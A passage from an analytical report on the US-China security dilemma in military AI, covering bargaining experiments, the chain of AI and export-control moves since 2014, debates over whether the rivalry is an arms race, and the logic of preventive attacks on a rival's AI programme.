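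States in the model also have no reason to look tough. A real government bargaining over Taiwan or tariffs wants its rival to think it is determined, but the deployments and warnings that make it look determined can also make it look greedy. Washington might send ships through the Taiwan Strait to show that it would keep its promises, and Beijing might take this as preparation for an attack.

Finally, the two officials update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, but someone with a strong enemy image might explain away every sign of restraint. Researchers have tested how real people behave in simplified versions of the problem.

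### Whether players can reassure each other

Kydd thought that states could escape the problem by starting small. In his fuller model they play two rounds, and the first can matter more or less than the second. A security seeker can show that it is not greedy by holding back in the first round, but only if a greedy state would be unwilling to do the same.

With the payoffs above, a greedy state that holds back in the first round always gives up one point, multiplied by the size of the first round relative to the second. If the other state is a security seeker, the greedy state can then exploit its trust in the second round and get 3 points instead of 1. If it puts the probability that the other is a security seeker at *t*, pretending adds an average of 2*t* points in the second round, so it will not pretend if the first round is at least 2*t* times as large as the second. The first round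 must also be small enough for a security seeker to accept the risk of holding back. When *t* is below 0.5, it can be at most 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*) times as large as the second.

If each state puts the probability that the other is a security seeker at only 0.23, like the official who overlooked fear, a suitable first round has to be between 0.46 and 0.86 times as important as the second. Kydd concluded that two security seekers can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other. But if being caught unarmed is worth −2, the range shrinks to between 0.18 and 0.22. Two governments that each feared the other gaining a decisive AI advantage would have to find this narrow range without knowing exactly how much the other trusted them.

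Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's idea with 321 participants, nearly all of them undergraduates at Purdue University in the United States. A computer paired them at random and made each player either "benign" or "hostile". Two benign players could each earn a dollar in the second round by cooperating, which corresponds to holding back. A benign player earned 67 cents for defecting alone, 33 cents if both players defected, and nothing for cooperating while the other defected. These are the payoffs for a security seeker in the table above, divided by three.

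Players knew their own type but only the chance that the other player was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second. After the first round, players saw what the other had done, guessed the other's type and said how confident they were. The researchers collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions.

Kydd's mechanism worked to some extent. When the first round was worth little, benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves, because hostile players risked little by pretending to be benign. When the first round was worth twice as much as the second, benign players made nearly 85 percent of the cooperative moves, but they cooperated less often because they had more to lose. Pairs of benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the stakes in the first were moderate.

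Benign pairs still cooperated much less than the model predicted. Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions to favour cooperation, and in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes the model predicted that benign pairs would always cooperate in the second round. With all levels of trust pooled, the cooperation rate peaked at just over 40 percent. When each player had a two-thirds chance of being benign, it peaked at 54 percent. When the chance was one third, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time, even with first-round stakes in the middle of the range.

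Many benign players seem to have been too pessimistic. They defected in the first round 43.4 percent of the time when a rational player would have cooperated. In one such situation, cooperating would have earned them 91 cents on average, while defecting earned 65. When the other player cooperated, trust rose by an average of 0.19 among those who had defected, compared with 0.25 among those who had cooperated. The defectors also guessed the other player's type correctly less often, 65 percent of the time compared with 79 percent. They might have been justifying a choice they had already made, which would also be a problem in a government that had just paid for an arms programme.

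If security seekers arm 43 percent of the time, as the students' behaviour suggests, an observer who starts with a 0.6 probability that a rival is a security seeker should lower it to about 0.39 after seeing the rival arm. That is between the two officials' conclusions, but already below the lower bar. Students playing for small sums can't show how often frightened governments arm, but their choices do show that it can be a serious mistake to assume peaceful people will nearly always cooperate.

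Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realists are wrong to say that rational states must assume the worst, but may be right about how some people behave. If worst-case thinking varies from person to person, a government's response to a rival's restraint could depend on who is in charge.

### Striking first against the other country

The Purdue experiment did not consider the players' nationality. *War or Peace?* (2017), an article in Frontiers in Psychology, tested whether people are more likely to strike first when they know the other player is from a rival country. The participants were 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese university students.

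Each player had 30 seconds to decide whether to press a red button. If neither player pressed it, an American participant received $14. If the American pressed first, they received $12 and the other player got nothing. If the other player pressed first, the American got nothing. Neither player could retaliate. Each student played once against someone from each of the three countries, seeing only the other player's national flag. The students played at different times, so the researchers matched their decisions afterwards to work out the payments.

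If both press, and each is equally likely to be faster, an American earns $6 on average. Leaving the button alone then earns more only if the other player is at least 75 percent likely to leave it alone, which happens to match the higher threshold in the worked example. American students expected 52 percent of Chinese students to press, so on these payoffs alone most of them had good reason to press first. But participants often attacked less than they expected others to, which the researchers attribute to a sense of fairness or morality. People playing this game were somewhat more restrained than the worked model would suggest, while the students at Purdue were less restrained.

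Chinese students struck Americans 12 percentage points more often than they struck other Chinese students, and struck Japanese students 20 points more often. They also expected 46 percent of Americans to strike them, compared with 34 percent of other Chinese. The more likely students thought a military conflict with the other country was, the more likely they were to strike, with the odds rising about 23 percent for each extra point on a seven-point scale.

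The American students struck Chinese, Japanese and American players at almost the same rate, and expected about half of each group to strike them. The researchers suggest that these East Coast students may have been more individualistic and liberal, and more anxious not to seem racist, than the Chinese and Japanese students. The difference between the American and Chinese students fits a survey experiment on perspective-taking by Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), who found stronger signs of security-dilemma thinking among Chinese respondents than among Americans.

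The researchers then tested whether players had pressed the red button out of fear or malice. Those who had pressed it could switch to a blue button, which gave both players $12 in the American version. Switching cost them nothing and spared the other player. In every country, more than half switched regardless of the other player's nationality, although fewer did so against foreigners than against compatriots. Anyone who took a press of the red button as proof of malice would therefore have been wrong more often than not. An official who overlooks fear makes the same mistake. The groups behind this result were small, with only 33 Americans, 45 Chinese and 72 Japanese.

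A second experiment tested whether news coverage changes behaviour. Researchers randomly assigned 127 American adults, recruited online, to watch one of two CNN interviews about economic ties between the United States and China. One presented the relationship as beneficial to both countries and the other as harmful competition. Those who saw the negative interview then struck Chinese players 13 percentage points more often than Japanese players. Among those who saw the positive interview, the gap was 3 points, which could easily be chance.

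This evidence is weaker than it appears. The test of whether the interviews changed how participants treated the two nationalities just missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.067). Every participant watched an interview before playing the Chinese and Japanese rounds, so the study can't show whether the positive interview reduced attacks or the negative one increased them. The two groups also differed before they watched anything, since the people who would later see the positive interview attacked less often in a practice round against another American.

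The negative interview made people angrier about China's rise, and anger statistically explained part of the increase in attacks, while trust in China did not. The researchers still think fear was the main cause of attacks in both experiments, because few participants said they would attack someone who couldn't attack them. Both explanations could be true if anger made people expect worse from the other side. But if anger has a separate effect, a model in which countries arm only out of greed or fear leaves out an important cause.

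### When a committee judges the rival

Governments usually judge their adversaries in groups, and research gives little support for the hope that discussion corrects individual mistakes. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes, 2025) reports a large experiment on how people judge an adversary's resolve, meaning its willingness to bear costs to get its way. Groups initially judged the adversary's resolve to be significantly higher than individuals did, and then changed their minds less when they received new information. The researchers suggest that in small groups a first impression may matter more than any later signal, even a costly one.

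If groups judge intentions the way they judge resolve, a committee that begins by suspecting a rival will respond even less to the rival's restraint than the students at Purdue did. But resolve is different from greed. A frightened country may be extremely determined to defend what it has, so a committee that overestimated a rival's resolve might still see it as a security seeker, and might even avoid provoking it. The finding that groups update less is probably more relevant to reassurance than the finding that they start with a higher estimate of resolve.

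Other experiments disagree about when groups go wrong. In *Are more heads more motivated than one?*, an experiment unrelated to military affairs, Gangadharan and Grossman found that groups and individuals began with similar beliefs, but groups became more pessimistic and less accurate over time. In *Do groups fight more?*, Ke, Morath and Seelos (2023) let players either fight over resources or take a safe alternative. People were more likely to fight as part of a group than alone, even though the expected monetary gain from fighting was the same.

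*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (Kertzer, Holmes, LeVeck and Wayne, 2022) tested three biases that make people more hawkish. People tend to undervalue an offer because an adversary made it, to assume that harmful acts are deliberate, and to gamble when they face a loss. Across three large experiments, groups showed these biases as strongly as individuals did. Neither giving a group a leader nor making it more diverse made a significant difference. In the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn’t just one man making call?* (2022), Kertzer said that deliberation was unlikely to reduce this kind of risk-taking.

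The first of these biases could especially undermine reassurance. If Beijing offered to limit a military AI system, American officials might think less of the limit because China had proposed it. They would then mistake a real sacrifice for an empty gesture, and further discussion among themselves would probably not correct the mistake.

### How far students stand in for officials

Students and survey respondents differ from officials in experience, and they risk only a few dollars. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that the low rates of cooperation may not apply fully to officials. They argue that if officials are more rational than students, officials should follow Kydd's model more closely and cooperate more often. They also think economics students at a highly ranked university may understand a strategic game better than most people.

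More experience doesn't necessarily make people more willing to cooperate, though. Yoder and Haynes cite a comparison by Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz in which military officers were more reluctant than students to do nothing and gathered less information before deciding. The participants responded to realistic scenarios, so the result may not apply to an abstract game, but it does not suggest that officers would be more patient with a rival.

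Broader evidence suggests that officials and ordinary people respond to experiments in fairly similar ways. Kertzer (2022) compared 162 pairs of experimental results in which political elites and members of the public received the same treatment, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the differences between the two groups. In a separate experiment, Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo found that elite decision-makers and the American public interpreted costly signals in similar ways. They also ran an experiment with members of Israel's parliament, and found that how credible these politicians considered a signal depended more on their general views about foreign policy than on their military or political experience.

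This evidence is much weaker for China than for the United States. The Chinese participants in the button-pressing game were psychology students at one university in the southeast, and no experiment described here tested Chinese officials. Findings from American or Israeli politicians may not apply well to people who have spent their careers in the Communist Party, where contradicting an official view of the United States can be risky.

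Players of the button-pressing game had 30 seconds to decide, while governments usually take months to approve an arms programme. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer found that intuition favours retaliation and the deterrence model, while careful thought favours diplomacy and cooperation. The game may therefore exaggerate how readily officials would strike or arm in normal times, though it may be a better guide to a crisis. It may also understate their readiness, because students lose very little if they trust the wrong person, whereas an official who believes that AI will be decisive may fear losing the country's independence.

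The best evidence about actual officials comes from records of their discussions. Jost, Kertzer, Min and Schub (2024) studied 2,685 foreign policy deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and used machine learning to estimate how hawkish each of 1,134 participants was. The more hawks dominated a debate, the more likely the president was to choose conflict, even after the researchers accounted for the president's own views. Some of this may be because presidents invited more hawks when they already expected a confrontation. But the pattern fits Yoder and Haynes's suggestion that worst-case thinking varies from person to person. If it does, two administrations with the same intelligence about a Chinese AI programme could decide differently about whether to arm, depending on whom the president had asked for advice.

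## Military AI moves and the responses to them

American and Chinese officials have each justified military AI programmes by pointing to the other country's, as one would expect in a security dilemma. But officials can also cite a rival's programme to win a bigger budget, and some programmes began before the moves they supposedly answered. The case that one move caused another is stronger if people on the responding side cited the earlier move, if their own programme had not already begun, and if domestic or bureaucratic motives would not explain the response just as well.

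The table grades the evidence for the main links between military AI moves and responses since 2014. The evidence is strong if the responding side cited the earlier move and other causes explain little of its response, partial if other causes explain much of the response, and weak if they explain nearly all of it.

| Move and response | Did the responding side cite the move? | Had its programme already begun? | Other motives | Evidence of reaction |
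|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's military build-up, then the US Third Offset (2014) | Yes, along with Russia's | Only in part | Budget cuts | Strong |
| Third Offset, then Chinese military interest in AI (from 2015) | Yes, in military journals | Yes, on a small scale | Research funding | Partial |
| AlphaGo and White House AI reports (2016), then China's AI plan (2017) | Yes, according to advisers | Yes | Economic growth | Partial |
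| China's AI plan, then the Pentagon's AI strategy (2018–19) | Yes, China's AI investment in general | Yes | Bureaucratic momentum | Partial |
| Pentagon AI strategy, then China's turn to "intelligentized" warfare | Yes, in military journals | Yes | Existing doctrine | Weak |
| Chinese military modernisation, then US chip controls (2022) | Yes | Yes, against single companies | Industrial competition | Partial |
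| US chip controls, then Chinese mineral controls (2023–24) | Denied in 2023, open in 2024 | No | Bargaining power | Partial for 2023, strong for 2024 |
| The PLA's numbers, then Replicator (2023) | Yes | Only in part | Lessons from Ukraine | Strong |
| Replicator, then the drones in Beijing's parade (2025) | Not openly | Yes | Prestige at home | Weak |

### The Third Offset and what came before it

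In November 2014 US defence secretary Chuck Hagel launched an initiative that became known as the Third Offset strategy. In Pentagon usage, an offset makes up for an opponent's advantage with better technology. Washington had relied on small nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet army in the 1950s, and on precision-guided weapons from the 1970s. Hagel wanted breakthroughs in robotics, autonomous systems and big data, and he put his deputy, Robert Work, in charge. *Hagel Announces New Technology Initiative to Stay Ahead of China, Russia* (2014), a Military.com report on his speech, quotes his warning that China and Russia were modernising their forces to blunt America's edge.

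Hagel was also defending the Pentagon's budget. He complained that Congress's refusal to let the Pentagon trim pay and close unneeded bases would cost it about $30 billion the following year, and he warned that cuts could reach $1 trillion over ten years. This gave him a reason to stress foreign threats, but it doesn't explain his choice of technology. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, attributes the strategy to worry about Chinese and Russian networks of sensors and long-range missiles, which the insurgents American forces had fought for the previous 13 years did not have.

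The Chinese build-up that alarmed Hagel was partly a response to the United States. *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game* (2019), which Work wrote with Greg Grant for the Center for a New American Security, traces it to the 1991 Gulf War, when American forces routed an Iraqi army equipped with Russian and Chinese weapons. In 1993 President Jiang Zemin told the PLA to prepare for high-technology wars. In 1996 Washington sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan after Chinese missile tests, and the PLA could not track them. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. China's military spending rose by at least 620 percent in real terms between 1996 and 2015. Either government can therefore present itself as responding to the other, depending on which events it starts from.

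Work and Grant also describe a patient Chinese plan to move from inferiority to parity and then to superiority. They concede that Chinese strategists do not describe their aims this way, and they infer the plan largely from what the PLA bought. But a government that only reacted to each American success might have bought many of the same weapons. Jervis's point that people see a rival as more deliberate than it is applies here, although Work and Grant may still be right about China's goal.

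### AlphaGo and China's 2017 AI plan

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines how Chinese military writers saw American AI, using 140 Chinese articles published between 1988 and 2022. Military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics wrote most of the articles. The writers showed very little interest in the subject until 2015, just after Hagel's speech. Ninety of the articles mentioned the United States, which they named more often than all other countries combined.

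Many of these writers believed that Washington had adopted the Third Offset to keep or widen its lead over China and Russia. Wang Li, who worked for the state-owned defence company CETC, wrote in 2017 that China urgently needed to catch up in military AI. CETC was developing drone swarms at the time, so it stood to gain from any funding this urgency brought. The sample also overrepresents enthusiasts, because the researchers chose articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles, and people who write such articles usually favour the technology. A few did not, including Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned that reforming the PLA around a vague idea of AI could harm it.

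In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. More than 280 million people watched, most of them Chinese, according to Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University co-wrote an article on AlphaGo's military potential that became the most cited of the 140 articles. In another article, he argued that China had been able to catch up gradually in earlier military technologies but might never catch up in AI, because it might not have time to do so during a war.

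A London laboratory owned by Google built AlphaGo to play Go, not for the American military, but Chinese defence writers treated it as part of the same contest as the Third Offset. Similarly, many Americans later treated DeepSeek's model as a Chinese national achievement.

In October 2016 the White House published two reports on AI, and many Chinese strategists concluded that Washington was making AI a national priority. In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. Some American analysts noticed strong similarities to the White House reports. Quartz, summarising a New York Times report, wrote that two anonymous professors who had advised the government thought AI victories over human Go players had played a role in the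 plan, but they did not say how large a role.

China already had an AI policy, however. In 2016 officials drew up a three-year AI programme to carry out a 2015 State Council policy. CSET's translation, *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, shows that they presented it mainly as a way to create new economic growth. The government had funded AI research since the late 1980s. Companies were also investing, and DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) reported that start-ups were filling investors' diaries and that the Shanghai metro carried advertisements for English lessons taught by AI. American successes probably made the plan more ambitious and brought it forward, but China would very likely have had a national AI policy without them.

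Chinese anxiety about American military AI also began earlier. The earliest of the 140 articles, from 1988, urged China to feel some urgency about American computer systems for military decisions.

### The Pentagon's AI strategy and "intelligentized" warfare

China's plan alarmed Washington in turn. Former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice said that when China promised to do whatever it took to surpass the United States, "you're going to get a response". Brookings listed mostly economic and legal responses, including tighter screening of Chinese investment, scrutiny of academic exchanges, tariffs on particular industries and more prosecutions for economic espionage.

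The Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video, in April 2017, three months before China published its AI plan. It set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018, and in February 2019 it published a summary of its AI strategy, which cited Chinese and Russian investment in military AI. China's plan probably helped officials win support for work they had already begun.

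In October 2017 Xi told the Communist Party's congress to speed up the "intelligentization" of the armed forces. According to CSET, Chinese doctrine describes modernisation in three overlapping phases: mechanisation, then "informatization" (the use of information technology to command forces and guide weapons), then intelligentization, which adds AI. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon.

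In *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, Dahm (2020), a retired American naval intelligence officer, found that Chinese military authors cited the Pentagon's strategy and its AI centre as evidence that the United States wanted to dominate the field. He reported that the military scholars he read all thought China was well behind, at a time when many Americans thought China was winning. Writers in both countries therefore believed they had grounds to demand more effort.

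The Pentagon published its strategy more than a year after Xi gave his instruction, so the strategy cannot have caused China's turn to intelligentized warfare. Dahm also argues that the new ideas extend older doctrine. Since the early 2000s the PLA has planned to win by paralysing an opponent's information networks, and its writers now want to use AI to do this faster. Americans tend to look for drones and lethal attacks when they assess Chinese military AI, so they may watch the wrong programmes. Chinese writers borrow American concepts, such as the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act) model of combat decisions, but use them for their own purposes.

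PLA thinking was also less settled than the official slogans suggested. Four years after Xi's speech, Bassler and Noon wrote in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* (2021) that the PLA had yet to adopt a definition of intelligentization, let alone a formal plan. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) concluded that the PLA aimed to gain an edge over the United States, but that its success remained uncertain.

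### Chips and minerals

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Officials said China was using such technology to modernise its armed forces. Concern about China's military was a real motive but not the only one. Washington had already restricted Huawei and other Chinese companies for several years, and in August Congress had passed a law to subsidise American chip factories. In September Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, a goal that went well beyond denying chips to China's military.

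*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* attributes the controls to American claims that China was winning the AI race, but it offers little evidence of how officials made the decision. They could have imposed the same controls to preserve an existing lead.

China responded with its own export controls nine months later, in July 2023. Its commerce ministry announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, metals used in chips, radar and infrared sensors. The ministry denied that it was targeting any country, but Wei Jianguo, a former vice minister of commerce, told the state newspaper China Daily that the controls were only the start of China's countermeasures.

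Later responses were much faster. Washington tightened its chip rules on 17 October 2023, and Beijing announced controls on graphite three days later. Beijing may also have aimed the graphite controls at the European Union, which had just opened an investigation into Chinese electric cars. On 2 December 2024 Washington added 140 entities to its trade blacklist and restricted exports of the fast memory that AI chips need. The next day Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony specifically to the United States.

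China could respond within a day because it had prepared in advance. It had passed an export control law in 2020 that provided for retaliation, and it dominated the world's supply of these minerals. The preparations were probably a reaction to American restrictions on Huawei, which had shown Chinese leaders what they might face.

These exchanges are the clearest spiral in the record, but officials can also read them as support for the deterrence model. After the clash over rare earths in autumn 2025, Washington suspended its new export rule for a year, and Beijing suspended its newest controls in return. A Chinese official could conclude that firmness had made the Americans back down, while an American official could conclude that China would use any dependence as a weapon and that the United States had to find other suppliers before the next dispute. Both conclusions are reasonable, and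 both would make the next round harder to avoid.

### Replicator and the Beijing parade

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. She said it would help the United States overcome China's biggest advantage, its greater numbers of ships, missiles and people. American officials have rarely named the rival behind a programme so directly. Planners thought Replicator would work because the war in Ukraine had shown how useful cheap drones could be and the Pentagon had already experimented with swarms, but its scale and deadline came from concern about China.

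By its August 2025 deadline, the Pentagon's Replicator initiative had reportedly fielded hundreds of systems instead of the planned thousands. A Chinese planner who believed the original announcement would have prepared for a much larger force than the one that existed.

On 3 September 2025 China marked the 80th anniversary of Japan's defeat with a military parade in Beijing. It included drones designed to fly alongside fighter jets, large underwater drones and robotic ground vehicles. China had already shown a stealth attack drone and a large underwater drone at its 2019 parade, and CETC had flown a swarm of 200 fixed-wing drones in May 2018. *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania, 2020) found that the weapons China advertised as autonomous or intelligent built on its existing strengths in drones and missiles. The 2025 display could still look like China's answer to Replicator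 because it came two years after Hicks's speech.

China's drones were still partly a reaction to the United States, though not to Replicator. According to the Hoover Institution essay, an exhibit on future warfare at China's military museum showed a drone swarm attacking an aircraft carrier. The PLA had been thinking about American carriers since at least 1996. The parade likewise cannot have prompted the American drive for cheap drones, because Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had ordered a rapid expansion two months before it.

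By 2026 each military was running so many programmes that few new ones were clearly responses to a particular move by the other. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 put speed first and set up flagship projects, including one on swarms. The Chinese Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 plan called for faster development of uncrewed, intelligent forces and of ways to counter such forces. Both documents continued work that had begun years before.

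Qi (2026) of Peking University writes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that each country often sees the other's new deployments as pressure and puts equal or greater resources into catching up. Qi thinks they could "win the race but lose security". But he says the problem is not simply a security dilemma, because both sides want to change the balance in their favour with AI, not just preserve the status quo. This is a notable admission from a Chinese scholar, since Beijing describes its military policy as defensive. Like Jackson, he describes two states that are each partly greedy and partly afraid. Reassurance might remove some of the fear, but neither government would readily give up the advantage it hopes to gain.

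### How each military reads the other's use of force

China has not fought a major war since 1979, so American analysts have no recent Chinese battlefield record to study. They rely on exercises, parades, procurement notices and articles in military newspapers. According to the Hoover essay, the number of drones in a swarm is a poor guide to its capability, because nobody can tell how autonomous the drones are by watching them. Military newspapers are also an uncertain guide. Dahm says PLA writers often disagree, and Western analysts have to distinguish the leadership's orders from one officer's opinion.

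The PLA has long tried to make up for its lack of combat experience by studying American wars, but it does not always interpret them accurately. Only 8 percent of the weapons that American forces used in the 1991 Gulf War were guided, according to Work and Grant, yet these influenced Chinese planning more than the unguided ones did.

Confidence in a rival's technology can lead a country to mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. When American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Washington apologised and said it had given the bombs the wrong coordinates. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav government office on the same street. Chinese leaders rejected the apology because they did not believe American forces could make such an error. A Chinese officer who thinks American targeting software is extremely reliable would have the same reason to treat a misdirected strike as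 deliberate.

American forces have since used AI openly in combat. In 2024 officials said that Maven had helped find targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria, and in March 2026 the admiral commanding US forces in the Middle East said they were using AI to sift data in the war with Iran. The same month a Chinese defence ministry spokesman condemned giving algorithms power over life and death. But several of the 140 Chinese articles urged the PLA to keep tracking foreign armies' use of AI and learn from it, and an officer could sincerely think American use of AI reckless and still conclude that China needed the same tools.

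### Whether this is an arms race

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre argued that military competition in AI was not then an arms race. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires two or more countries to increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry and not for domestic reasons. Wallace thought growth of 4 or 5 percent a year in real terms was normal and growth above 10 percent was a sign of a race. The countries also had to be roughly comparable in strength and to shape their policies largely around each other.

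Scharre accepted that the United States and China met the conditions about strength and mutual influence, but not the one about spending. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. That figure is uncertain. Dahm reported $841 million of direct AI spending in the fiscal year 2021 request, about a sixth as much, but said that this left out AI inside other weapons programmes.

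Scharre's figure shows that military AI was a small part of the budget, but Wallace defines an arms race by how fast total spending grows. An arms race could begin while AI's share is small, and a country could spend heavily on AI without increasing its total budget.

More recent figures are mixed. The Pentagon's request for fiscal 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, about 1.3 percent of a budget of roughly $1 trillion. That would be growth of about 18 percent a year from $5 billion six years earlier, although the two figures count different things. China publishes no comparable number. Its announced military budget grew by 7.2 percent a year from 2023 to 2025 and by about 7 percent in 2026, which is faster than Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold for a race. In January 2026 Trump called for a US military budget of $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027, about 50 percent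 more than the year before. If Congress agreed, growth in American spending would far exceed Wallace's threshold, while Chinese growth would remain below it.

Chinese military spending grew by an average of 11 percent a year between 1996 and 2015, so China alone would have met Wallace's test throughout that period. American spending also rose quickly for part of it, but mainly to pay for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and by 2014 Hagel was complaining about cuts. This would therefore not be an arms race under Wallace's definition, though many American officers who watched the Chinese build-up would probably disagree.

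Scharre preferred to call the competition a security dilemma, and he thought it could be dangerous without being expensive. In the First World War, Germany developed poison gas partly because it feared that France was doing the same, and both armies suffered and neither gained much. With AI, each side might hand more decisions to machines just to keep up with the other's speed. Work asked how the United States should respond if its competitors let machines decide and the machines were faster, "even if they're bad".

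Haste can also make weapons less safe. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure to meet its schedule, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. That pressure came from a funding deadline rather than a foreign rival, but belief in an AI race would put similar pressure on officials testing military AI, whether or not spending figures showed that a race existed.

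### Whether different choices would have mattered

If the rivalry were mainly a spiral, different American choices should have led to a different China. Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021), in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, tested how much past choices affected American experts' views. They interviewed 15 experts on US-China relations, read many others and sorted their opinions into four schools by how aggressive and how capable each thought China was. They then estimated the probability each school would give to five possible futures, such as China lashing out militarily within ten years.

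The researchers then asked how those views would change if the past had been different. In their four alternative histories, the United States pressed Taiwan harder to prepare its defences, took a firmer line when China and the Philippines clashed over Scarborough Shoal in the South China Sea, stayed in the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement, or never invaded Afghanistan and Iraq. Most of the 80 new forecasts barely differed from the originals, and no future that had seemed likely became unlikely. In the school most worried about China, the estimated chance that China would lash out fell from 39 to 32 percent if Taiwan had armed itself better. Without the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, the estimated chance that China would try to seize Taiwan fell by only three percentage points.

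People who think China's aims owe little to American behaviour can cite this result, but it supports their view less than it seems to. The researchers themselves estimated the probabilities from what experts had said and written, and they called the project a pilot. The study also measured what Americans believe about China, not what China would have done. An analyst with a firm view of China might expect the same future whatever had happened in the past.

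The more important limitation is that none of the study's four alternatives had the United States do less to alarm Beijing. Most would have strengthened the American position in Asia, so at best they test whether more firmness would have helped. The researchers acknowledged leaving out the 1996 standoff over Taiwan, the Belgrade bombing and Trump's trade war, the events a spiral theorist would want to change. The study is therefore stronger evidence against the hawkish view that a tougher policy would have tamed China than against the view that American moves frightened it.

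## Attacking a rival's AI programme before it succeeds

A government that fears it cannot keep up with a rival's AI programme might try to stop that programme instead of expanding its own. It could launch a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, through a cyberattack on a data centre, sabotage at a chip factory or a missile strike.

The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why two states might fight over a coming shift in power even if both would prefer a deal. Suppose Beijing believes that in two years the United States will have a superintelligent system that can disable China's nuclear forces. Washington could promise never to use it that way, but once it had the system, nothing would force it to keep the promise. China's leaders would expect their position to get worse every month, and might decide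 to attack the American programme while they still could. The country that is behind has the stronger motive to attack, and in AI that is more likely to be China, although Americans usually worry about China building such a system first.

Distrust makes promises even less believable. In *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025), analysts at RAND, an American policy research organisation, described each side's views of the other's intentions as "extremely negative", although they thought both governments wanted to avoid an unwanted war.

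In 1963 and 1964, American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear programme before it could test a bomb. They decided against an unprovoked attack, and China carried out its first test in October 1964.

### The beliefs that have to hold together

An attack looks worthwhile only to leaders who believe that AI would give the rival a decisive advantage, that the rival will soon have such AI, that an attack would prevent this, and that their own country could bear the retaliation. A calculation with invented numbers shows how these beliefs combine.

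Suppose a country would suffer a loss of 100 if its rival gained lasting dominance. The expected loss an attack would prevent is 100 multiplied by three chances: that the rival's system would be decisive, that the rival will soon finish it if left alone, and that an attack would stop it. The attack looks worthwhile if this exceeds the expected loss from retaliation, measured on the same scale.

| What the official believes | Loss an attack would prevent | Cost of retaliation | Worth attacking? |
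|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive 0.8, soon 0.8, attack would work 0.7 | 45 | 30 | Yes |
| The same, but decisive only 0.5 | 28 | 30 | No |
| The same, but soon only 0.5 | 28 | 30 | No |
| The same, but attack would work only 0.4 | 26 | 30 | No |
| The same, but retaliation twice as costly | 45 | 60 | No |

Changing any one belief reverses the decision. Moderate errors also combine into a large one, because the chances are multiplied together. If the true chances were 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, the official in the first row would have overestimated each by 0.2, but an attack would prevent a loss of 18, not 45. Mistakes can prevent an attack too, when a government underestimates how close its rival is and so doesn't attack even though a better-informed one would.

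The calculation also assumes that a dominant rival would certainly abuse its position. If the official in the first row thought the chance of that was only 40 percent, the loss prevented would again fall to about 18. An enemy image can therefore change the decision even if the official judges the technology correctly. An image of decline lowers the expected harm from retaliation, because an official who thinks the rival is failing will expect it to hit back weakly or not at all.

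In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash found that the risk of a preventive attack is highest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Burdette and Demelash are still among the more sceptical writers on how likely such an attack is, presumably because they think few leaders will be confident enough in all of these beliefs to risk a war.

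Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, responded to this finding in his newsletter Import AI. He asked whether it is better to tell policymakers how powerful AI may become, which could tempt them to attack, or to say little and hope that the technology brings stability when it arrives. Telling leaders that AI will be decisive creates a needless danger if the claim is false. If it is true, leaders who understand the situation correctly might still attack, and correcting false beliefs would not prevent the war.

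### Threatening sabotage to keep the peace

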